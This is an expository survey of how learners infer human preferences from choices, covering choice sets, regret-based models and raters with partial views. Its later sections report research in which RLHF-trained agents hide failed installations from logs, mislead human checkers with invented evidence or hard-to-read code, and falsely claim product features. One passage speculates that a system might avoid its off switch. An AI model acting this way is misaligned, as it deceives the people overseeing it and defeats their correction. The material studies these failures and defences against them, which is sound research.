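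Economists have studied the same problem in consumer choices. In *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) explain why leaving out real options can be harmless. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If soup, salad and crisps are all on the menu, the person in the first example takes soup 67% of the time and salad 24%. A learner that ignores crisps and every lunch at which the person took them sees soup chosen at 73% of the remaining lunches. It infers the correct gap of 1 between soup and salad, but learns nothing about crisps.

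Assuming that people had options they lacked biases the estimate of their preferences. Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options, then estimated how much those people cared about the options' one known attribute. The estimate assumed that everyone had all five options. It was 11% too low when 10% of people lacked one option at random, and 36% too low when half did.

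*Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2022) narrows the conditions under which it is safe to use a smaller set of options than the person really had. The set is safe if, for example, the researcher fixes it in advance or draws it at random from the real options. A set built from a person's own purchases can violate these conditions, because different purchases would have produced a different set. In the paper's simulations, this did little damage.

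If a designer can list some options that the person definitely had, using only those is safer. If the list will inevitably include options the person lacked, it should also include the poor options they did have, so that a reasonable choice doesn't look like the worst one.

### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

Learners that use demonstrations usually assume that the person could have shown anything the robot can physically do. Jonnavittula and Losey instead build a small set of options from the demonstration. They add versions of it with random wobbles, fewer joystick commands or steadier commands, which the person could probably also have produced. Ten students tried this with a robot arm on three tasks where the controls prevented them from showing what they wanted. The robot inferred their goals more accurately than a standard learner, which reproduced the flawed demonstrations.

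People rarely demonstrate their bad options, so waiting for them to reveal their real options doesn't work well. A person with β = 5 and two options that differ in value by 1 has at most a 29% chance of choosing the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that scores situations rather than the person's actions. It learns to score a situation by how close it came to the end of a demonstration, and then looks for faster ways to make progress. The robot finished a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for one that imitated the demonstrations. The method assumes that the person reaches the right goal and is slow only because of the controls. If the person took a detour on purpose, the robot might remove it.

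Corrections raise the same problem. Jeon and colleagues treat a push on a robot's arm as a choice among all the pushes the person could have made. Someone who can't reach or move the arm far may push it less than they would like, and a learner that ignores this will infer that they wanted only a small change. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) compares a correction only with the robot's original movement and slight variations on the correction. In simulations, a robot that learned this way from demonstrations, corrections and preferences did about as well as one that knew the relevant features in advance. The learners also differed in other ways, so this result doesn't show how much the smaller sets of options helped.

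When a robot asks a person to compare two movements, it knows which options it showed them. The person may still overlook one, like the shopper with the peanuts, or see only part of what happened. They may also have other options in mind. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences* examines surveys in which people can say they would buy none of the products shown. Some people who give that answer may be thinking of a similar product sold elsewhere, and researchers who ignore this can get noticeably biased estimates of how much people value the products.

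A system that shows people different options depending on their preferences can also mislead a learner. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives an example with pets. A quarter of people are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat 25% of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose the dog 75% of the time. Nobody wants a fish. Cat people usually see only a cat and a dog, while dog people usually see a fish as well. Dogs then get 50% of the choices when there is no fish and 70% when there is one, so a learner that pools everyone's choices may conclude that fish make dogs more attractive.

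Tomlinson and colleagues find a similar effect in hotel bookings. Many users see hotels that already match their tastes and then pick the cheapest, which makes price look more important than it is. One correction weights each choice by 1 divided by the probability that this user would see this set of hotels. It works only if the researcher knows enough about users to estimate that probability.

### Treating the options as unknown

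A learner can also allow for several possible choice sets and average over them:

P(c | r) = Σ P(c | r, C) × P(C)

Here C is one possible choice set, P(C) is the learner's probability for it, and P(c | r, C) is the Boltzmann probability of choosing c from it.

If the learner in the sold-out soup example starts by assuming a 50% chance that soup was off the menu all along, ten lunches multiply the odds that soup is worth 0 by only 1.09, instead of more than 5,000. The learner remains unsure whether the person likes soup, which is reasonable because the person never had the chance to choose it.

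This takes a lot of computation, because each additional option doubles the number of possible sets. Ten options give more than 1,000 sets. The learner also needs a probability for each set, and these probabilities can be wrong too.

Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each person considered at least a certain number of options, without specifying those probabilities. In return, they accept a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate. They applied this method to households choosing a car insurance deductible, the part of a claim that the household pays itself. The model could explain the choices of more than three in four households only if they hadn't considered every deductible on offer. Once the model allowed for this, low risk aversion was enough to explain the data, although earlier studies of such choices had reported implausibly high levels.

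## What people judge when they compare two short clips of behaviour

When a system asks people to compare two clips, the options are known, but its designers still have to assume what people judge about each clip. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds, which can end before the consequences of the behaviour are clear. They assumed that raters compare only the reward collected within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider what was possible at the start of a clip and what is still possible at the end.

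### Partial return and regret

A clip's partial return, G, is the sum of the rewards in the clip. Researchers usually assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, with partial returns as the scores and β = 1.

Knox and colleagues replace G with minus the clip's regret. Let V\*(s) be the largest total reward that anyone could still collect from situation s onwards. If chance plays no part,

regret = V\*(start) − (G + V\*(end))

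Regret is how much the behaviour in the clip reduced the best total still available. It is 0 if every action was the best possible, and positive otherwise.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, a good decision can turn out badly, so the general formula for regret measures the decisions rather than how they turned out. It sums V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps in the clip, where Q\*(s, a) is the average total from taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high partial return, but it also has positive regret if the ticket was a bad buy.

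Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and drives at the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape is worth −1, a crash is worth −10, and the scrape was unavoidable.

| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
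|---|---|---|
| Best total from the start | 0 | −1 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Best total from the end | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 10 | 0 |

The partial return model predicts that 73% of raters will choose the car heading for the wall. The regret model predicts that more than 99.9% will choose the escape. If raters choose as the regret model predicts, a learner that assumes partial return will infer that the escape contained 10 units more reward than the other clip, when it contained 1 unit less.

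The two models agree when both clips start in the same situation, nothing in the task is random, and both clips run to the end of the task. The best total achievable from the start is then the same for both, and nothing is left to collect at the end.

### Which model predicts people better

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people who compared short drives by a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van lost 1 or 2 points per move, depending on the road surface. It gained 1 point for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination, and lost 1 for a roadblock and 50 for hitting a sheep. The participants learned these rewards as amounts of money and practised driving the van before comparing any clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

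The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average log loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin toss, so neither model predicted individual choices well. More direct evidence that people look beyond the reward in the clip came from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

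The researchers then learned a reward function under each model and trained a policy on it. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial return model, and without those pairs its policies did worse than driving at random.

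Part of the reason is that partial returns can leave out information that a learner needs, even when raters follow the model exactly. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change any choice between clips of equal length, but it can change the best policy. If the reward is −1 for each step until the van arrives, the best policy is to arrive as quickly as possible. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the best policy is then never to arrive.

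When people judge clips by partial return, the learner may also be unable to tell how much they would risk. Suppose a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares partial returns without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the learner can't tell which action is better. Someone who judges by regret prefers both risky clips to the safe one if the win is 11, and prefers the safe clip to both risky ones if it is 9.

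Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies. The proof assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they know little about the task. The method also takes more computation, because the best achievable total reward changes whenever the learner revises the reward function.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

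Most systems still assume that raters judge by partial return, and many of them work well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation by examining what such a system learns if raters actually judge by regret.

The learner looks for a score for each action in each situation, such that the totals over the clips explain the raters' choices. If the raters judge by regret, the scores that fit are the optimal advantages:

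A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Suppose a robot is two steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step, including a step spent standing still. Moving towards the goal then has an advantage of 0, standing still has −1 and moving away has −2.

The learner wrongly treats these scores as rewards, but a robot that maximises them still walks straight to the goal, because the scores along a route add up to at most 0, and they reach 0 only if every action is the best available. The mistake can also speed up training, because each score shows at once whether an action was good, while the true reward is −1 whatever the robot does.

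This depends on the best action scoring exactly 0 in every situation, and preferences between clips of equal length don't ensure that. Suppose all the learned scores are 1.5 too high. Walking to the goal then earns 3 in total, but standing still earns 0.5 per step forever, so the robot never arrives. If the scores are too low, a robot whose task should continue indefinitely may end it early to avoid further negative scores.

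In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared robots that treated the scores as rewards with robots that simply took the highest-scoring action in each situation. The two kinds of robot performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether a robot could earn a positive score by going round in a loop, and whether the task was supposed to end.

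Adding clips that continue after the end of the task helps, because nothing happens there and the correct score is 0. In the experiments, this moved the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change which is highest. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that the partial return assumption is safe, because the assumption often makes a system seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason.

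They also use this result to reinterpret the training of chat assistants. Raters usually compare single answers, and developers train the assistant as if an answer had no effect on the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score learned from the comparisons is a reward, but if it is an advantage, it already includes the later effects, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. This reading requires raters to judge how an answer will affect the conversation, which may be difficult.

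### When means become ends

The advantage is relatively harmless because it subtracts what was already possible at the start. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a learner that doesn't subtract this. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them only for her health. If she eats them only for her health, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but one that mistakes the vegetables for her goal will cook more of them.

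Their test environment has three states:

- **The common state** is worth 0. Each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε.
- **The means** costs 1 per step. The system can stay there or move on to the goal.
- **The goal** is worth M. The system then returns to the common state.

The paper's diagrams use M = 20 and ε = 1/15. With these values, a system that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal. It earns 19 in 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1, from staying at the means forever.

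A state's value is how much better off the system is there than elsewhere, if it acts optimally from then on. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the goal's value is 20 − 1.12 = 18.88, because the system receives 20 but uses up a step, which is worth 1.12 on average. The means comes one step earlier and gives a reward of −1, so its value is 18.88 − 1 − 1.12 = 16.76.

Suppose raters compare pairs of single steps that start in the same state. They prefer the step that leads to the more valuable state, but the learner assumes they prefer the step with more reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learner then ends up with the values in place of the rewards. It scores the three states at 0, 16.76 and 18.88. By these scores, staying at the means earns 16.76 per step, while the full round trip earns only 35.64 in 17 steps, or 2.10 per step. The system therefore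 stays at the means, where it actually loses 1 per step.

A much smaller error can have the same effect. With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value:

learned score = (1 − w) × reward + w × value

At w = 0.13, the scores are 0, 1.31 and 19.85. The goal still scores about 15 times as much as the means, but staying at the means earns 1.31 per step and the round trip earns 1.24. The share of value that is enough to cause the failure depends on the environment. It follows from a condition in Marklund and colleagues' appendix:

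| Worth of the goal (M) | Average steps in the common state (1/ε) | Share of value (w) above which the system stays at the means |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 12.6% |
| 20 | 100 | 6.1% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

For any fixed share above zero, the system ends up with the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Two properties of the environment make a slight mix-up severe. The states with high reward must be hard to revisit, so that the system collects that reward only rarely. There must also be a state with high value that the system can occupy often, although its true reward is well below average. A small score collected at every step can then add up to more than a large one collected occasionally.

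Raters who judge by regret need not cause this failure. In the first version of the environment, the advantage of staying at the means is −2.12, and the advantage of moving on is 0. Apart from a constant, the advantage is the true reward plus potential shaping, with V\* as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that such shaping doesn't change which policies are best. The system gets credit only once for reaching a promising state, so it gains nothing by waiting there.

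The difference depends on the learner as well as the raters. If two clips start in the same situation and chance plays no part, subtracting the start value doesn't change the choice. A learner that scores actions can still score staying lower than moving on. Marklund and colleagues' learner scores only states, so it gives the means the same score however long the system has been there.

An earlier experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge illustrates the problem. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and a system trained on human feedback stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward had risen as the system climbed. A hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder could fail in a similar way. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A system rewarded for each short success might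 keep repeating the short exercise, because a cured patient would stop coming.

The same mistake could make a system avoid its off switch. If people want it to shut down and reward it for steps towards shutting down, it may stay on to keep collecting that reward. This scenario is speculative, and the theorem covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect people's anticipation of later reward to influence learned rewards in practice, but probably not as an exact mixture of reward and value.

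### Separating goals from beliefs

A learner could avoid mistaking means for ends by estimating reward and value separately. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that it score each clip by its bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = G + V(end)

Here V is the person's estimate of the reward that will follow the clip, and it can be wrong. The learner fits both r and V to the person's choices, then optimises only r. It can tell r and V apart because r counts at every step of a clip, while V counts only once, at the end. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels and only r affects the choice.

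Suppose a robot is looking for treasure, which is on the right side of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot that leaves the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. A learner that assumes regret and knows the true map will conclude that something on the left is desirable. A learner that assumes the bootstrapped return can instead attribute the choice to the person's belief that the left edge is close to the treasure.

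Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. A reward function must be able to express the person's preferences over whole futures, and the person must judge each clip by the future they imagine will follow it. If both hold, then in any pair of r and V that fits all the person's preferences between clips, r ranks whole futures correctly.

The approach also tolerates some errors about what people judge. The table shows whether unlimited data would lead the learner to the person's goals.

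| What the person judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Learning two functions takes a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At five seconds per comparison, that would take a person about 21 hours. Showing clips that end in the same place speeds up learning, especially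 when differences in value are large.

The method hasn't been tested on real raters, who may also miss part of what happened in a clip. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) adds that people may not divide the world into the same situations as the system does. The learner would then have to infer both which situations people distinguish and how they value them.

### Training raters to fit the model

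In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) try to make raters behave more like the model instead of improving the model. They want to change how people turn their values into choices without changing the values themselves. They used the delivery task again and taught everyone its rewards, then tried three ways of steering people towards partial return or regret.

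The first was to show each clip's partial return or regret beside it. Groups of about 40 people made choices that fitted the displayed quantity significantly better than a control group's choices did, and the resulting reward functions led to near-optimal driving more often. This shows that people can adapt, but the method is impractical because anyone who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function.

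The second method taught people to calculate one of the quantities and practise using it. With ten people per group, this also had a significant effect for both models. Training people to use regret led to better reward functions, but training them to use partial return led to worse ones, even though their choices fitted the model better. The researchers attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out, which raters can't restore by following the model more closely.

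Real raters would have to apply the training to a task whose rewards nobody has written down. As a step towards this, the researchers trained people on the delivery task and then tested them on a spaceship task with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret had no measurable effect on how well people's choices fitted the regret model. Those trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the rule. The control group's choices were also fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement. The learned rewards still improved in both trained groups. This is hard to explain for the group trained in regret, and may be due to chance because the groups were so small.

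The third method, which took the least effort, was to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people's answers slightly towards partial return, and the shift was statistically significant. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved their answers towards regret, but not significantly. Each group had only nine people.

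In a version with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked another group which path they would prefer to start with. The question was meant to make people judge each clip by its reward plus the change in prospects, including any luck. The only significant shift was towards judging by regret, which ignores luck. A designer therefore can't assume that a new wording works as intended without testing it on people whose rewards are known.

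None of these methods corrects a rater's false beliefs about the task, and regret is hard to judge without knowing what good behaviour looks like. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could also deliberately ask different questions and combine the answers. Designers would learn from judgements of outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from judgements of decisions that it is better not to buy a ticket.

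## Human raters who cannot see everything the system did

Raters who judge clips exactly as the learner assumes can still reward the wrong behaviour if a clip leaves something out. In an early experiment, people rated videos to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball in the video. The same problem arises when software agents run commands or read web pages in the background and the user sees only the result. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF learns from raters who see only part of what happened.

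### What the learner maximises

In their model, the system sees everything and the rater sees only a record, such as a log. From the log, the rater forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each run that could have produced it. Write G for a run's return, meaning its total reward. The rater values a run at the average return of the runs they think may have happened:

G_obs(run) = Σ B(run′ | log of the run) × G(run′)

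The rater then chooses between two logs by the Boltzmann rule, so the log-odds of a choice equal β times the difference in G_obs. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw both runs in full, so it treats the log-odds as β times the difference in G. If each run always produces the same log, a learner with unlimited comparisons recovers G_obs, up to a constant. The system it trains maximises the average of G_obs, called J_obs, instead of the average true return, J.

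If the rater knew the system's policy and reasoned perfectly about it, their mistakes about single runs would cancel out, so the two averages would be equal. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

A rater can overestimate a run or underestimate it. For any policy,

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures relative to the truly best policy, without referring to intentions. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases the average overestimation and has a higher J_obs. It shows overjustification if it reduces the average underestimation but has a lower J.

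They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the best policy doesn't maximise J_obs, at least one of these failures must occur. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so overestimation must be higher or underestimation must be lower.

### Hiding a failed installation

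In the paper's first example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. The agent can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages. With that instruction, a success still appears in the log, but after a failure the log looks as if the agent had stopped after installing the driver. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so each one carries an extra penalty r.

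Suppose the installation works half the time and r is 1. When the log shows only the driver, the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure.

| Policy | True average return (J) | Average return the rater believes in (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Install only the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A visible failure gives a return of −4 and a hidden one gives −5. But the rater cannot tell from the log whether the system hid a failure or stopped after the driver, which gives 1, so the rater values the log at the average, −2. RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors. Its return is 0.5 lower per run than that of a policy that shows them, although the rater believes it is 1 higher.

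Hiding errors looks better to the rater than showing them whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here. The loss can be much larger than 0.5. If r is 20 and suspicion is 10%, hiding errors has a true average of −6.5, 10 worse than showing them, but the rater believes the average is 4.75.

More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose r is 1, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the rater's suspicion is 90%. The best policy is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1. But the rater thinks a short log probably hides a failure, and values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with errors shown has an average return of −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so RLHF selects that policy even though the installation will probably fail. This is overjustification, and it lowers the return by 3.5 per run.

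In the second example, silence in the log has the opposite meaning. After installing Python, an agent may install NumPy, a library for numerical work, which is worth 5 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. By default the log shows only errors, so a success produces no message. A verbose setting also reports successes, but the rater finds the long log annoying, which takes 1 off the value of a success. If the installation works half the time, the default setting is best and adds 2 on average.

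A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success values a silent log at 4.5 more than Python alone. RLHF then selects the policy of skipping NumPy, which adds nothing. If the rater is only 10% sure, RLHF selects the verbose setting, which adds 1.5.

Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices. As they varied the rater's beliefs and the penalty, the selected policy changed where the formulas predicted, with four exceptions in the NumPy example and none in the CUDA example.

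### When a model of the rater's belief is enough

A learner that knows the rater's belief can look for a return function that explains the choices once it is averaged over that belief. With unlimited data, this identifies the true returns up to a constant if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Here B is the table of the rater's beliefs, and im Γ contains every return function that some reward function can produce. The kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero for each log, and so never affects the rater's choices. The condition therefore requires that any change to the rewards that alters the returns must also alter the rater's evaluation of at least one log.

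The NumPy example meets this condition. The learner can work out the value of Python alone from logs that leave no doubt about what happened. It takes the return for installing Python and then failing at NumPy, and removes the effect of the failure, which it knows from comparing runs that fail immediately with runs that do nothing. The trusting rater values a silent log at 4.5 more than Python alone. If the learner knows that this rater is 90% sure a silent log means NumPy was installed, it can infer that NumPy is worth 4.5/0.9 = 5.

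The CUDA example doesn't meet the condition, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the learner can infer from their choices only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 on average. The learner could conclude that success is worth 110 with errors suppressed and −90 without, and still explain every choice. An agent trained on those rewards would suppress errors, even though the learner's model of the rater was correct.

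Ordinary RLHF selected a suboptimal policy in all four test settings. A learner that modelled the rater's belief selected the best policy in three of them, but in one of those three the ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. They also construct a case where a return function that fits all the feedback leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would.

If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. The multiplier depends on how close the problem is to being ambiguous. The trusting rater is 90% sure, and a learner that assumes 85% infers that NumPy is worth 5.3 instead of its true value of 5. The sceptical rater is 10% sure and so values a silent log at only 0.5 more than Python alone. A learner that assumes 5% for this rater infers that NumPy is worth 10, although its error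 about the belief is also 5 percentage points.

### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people think in features, because nobody reading a log assigns a probability to every possible history of the computer. Each feature contributes to the rating the strength of the rater's belief that it is present, multiplied by how much the rater values it, and the rating is the sum of these contributions. In the robot hand example, a learner that correctly modeled the raters' belief that they had seen a grasp could attribute their approval to grasping.

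In one of their examples, a reviewer judges code by its security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece of code has a vulnerability that the reviewer misses, and the other pieces have none. The ratings then contain no information about how the reviewer values vulnerabilities, so a reward function that favours them fits as well as the true one. Adding one piece of code with a vulnerability that the reviewer notices solves this. Suppose the reviewer rates valid code at 2 and similar code with an obvious vulnerability at −3. The learner can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 and correct the rating of the code with the missed vulnerability from 2 to −3.

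Raters therefore don't have to notice a problem every time. It is enough if weighted sums of the features they believe they saw, across all the examples, can give the true features of any possible behaviour. But the learner needs an accurate model of what the reviewer noticed in each piece of code, and it has to detect vulnerabilities that the reviewer can't.

Lang and Forré relax the first requirement by showing that the learner's model of the rater need not be exact. The model must be able to reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the exact model allows, and it must leave no ambiguity about the true returns. These two conditions conflict because a broader model is more likely to include the right combinations but can leave more return functions that fit the ratings.

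Prior knowledge about what people value can help resolve the ambiguity caused by a rater's limited view. In a small-grid example, a hand has to press a button, and a rater watching from below can't tell some positions from their mirror images. A learner that allows any reward for pressing could assign a reward in one position and an equal penalty in its mirror image, and the two would cancel out in the rater's evaluation. Assuming that people don't care about orientation removes this ambiguity.

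For real tasks, Lang and Forré propose using a large pretrained model to represent both the features of the behaviour and the rater's beliefs about them. They are encouraged by research that extracts concepts people can understand from the internal representations of language models. Their work is theoretical, so it is still unclear whether such a model would represent raters' beliefs well enough.

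### When a helpful assistant hides information

RLHF can reward a system for hiding errors because the system gains from the rater's mistakes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an assistant that shares the person's goal, and so has no such incentive, must sometimes hide information from the person. The paper defines an action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and given the person strictly more information.

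The best assistant often reveals errors. Suppose an installation works half the time, and running an experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs it only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows nothing beyond what the person knows never needs to interfere with what the person sees, provided the person plays their part of the best joint strategy.

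This changes when the assistant knows more. In another example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, only some of which work with their other software. The assistant knows which ones work, but can only remove entries from the list. The best it can do is remove the incompatible versions, so that whatever the person picks will work. This works even if the person doesn't know that the assistant changed the list.

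A person who does know the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one, because the short list shows which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that avoids interference, if we judge the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action. Knowing the policy is also part of what would make J_obs equal to J in Lang and colleagues' model.

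If the assistant could simply tell the person which versions work, it wouldn't need to hide any. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice anyway, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. (In the partially observable off-switch game, limits on communication similarly gave an assistant a reason to act without asking.)

Two other reasons for interference come from how people choose. The first is to find out what someone wants. Suppose a person has to choose between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant makes one of them look like a machine built around graphics processors. The person's choice then reveals which kind they prefer, which helps the assistant choose for them later, but the assistant has misled them about the choice in front of them. It would not need to do this if the person could state their preferences and the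 assistant could tell them what it knows.

The second is human error. A person has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the values, while a summary shows only which setting is better, so its reader expects the better one to be worth 4. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The calculation ignores the manual's length, so the gain comes entirely from the assumption that people choose more carelessly when less is at stake.

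Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. The person could see one part of each product's value, and the assistant could see another part for some of the products. When the assistant had no information of its own, hiding products only lowered the payoff. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a point. If the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products, and so made the choice for the person.

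Someone who notices a missing entry can't easily tell whether the assistant removed it to help them or to look better. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they hide information and let people override that decision.

### Tests with language models

Raters can also miss things because they have too little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to check an answer about a long text, and ten students ten minutes to check a program. The answers and programs came from two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which are small and old by current standards. For the questions, they trained with two reward models, one based on ratings of similar answers and one on general chat preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how the students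 checked code.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points while the share of correct outputs hardly changed, as deceptive inflation predicts. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't making less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct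 instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

What a chatbot tells people can also shape what they believe, which Lang and colleagues left out of their model. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. A larger language model played the customers, who chose one of three products or none and then compared the service they had received. A purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and one that did scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

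When the assistant trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the trained assistant claimed that two of the three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when none did.

Liang and colleagues then simulated the result of each purchase and showed it to the raters before they judged the service. Training on these ratings raised the assistant's true score above zero and increased satisfaction. The assistant no longer had an incentive to exaggerate, even when the simulation was wrong, because the simulated result didn't depend on what the assistant had claimed. In an online study with real people, the assistant trained with simulated results also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction.

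Another possible remedy is to ask the system about what raters can't see. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies agents that learn to answer such questions from an evaluator's feedback. If an agent can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, it gets better feedback by saying what the evaluator would believe than by answering honestly. The paper proves that, in this case, every agent that stays capable across situations becomes such an "evaluation simulator". Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the agent may still become a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in other situations, because honest and simulating agents behave identically until they reach those situations.

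*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second language model to monitor everything the agent did. The monitor gets a reward for exposing deception, a third model checks its claims against the record, and the agent gets a penalty for each confirmed claim. In theory, this works if the penalty outweighs the gain from deceiving the rater. In the CUDA example with a 50% success rate and r = 1, the agent appears to gain 1 per run by hiding errors. Half the runs end in a hidden failure, so a penalty of more than 2 for each hidden failure would be enough.

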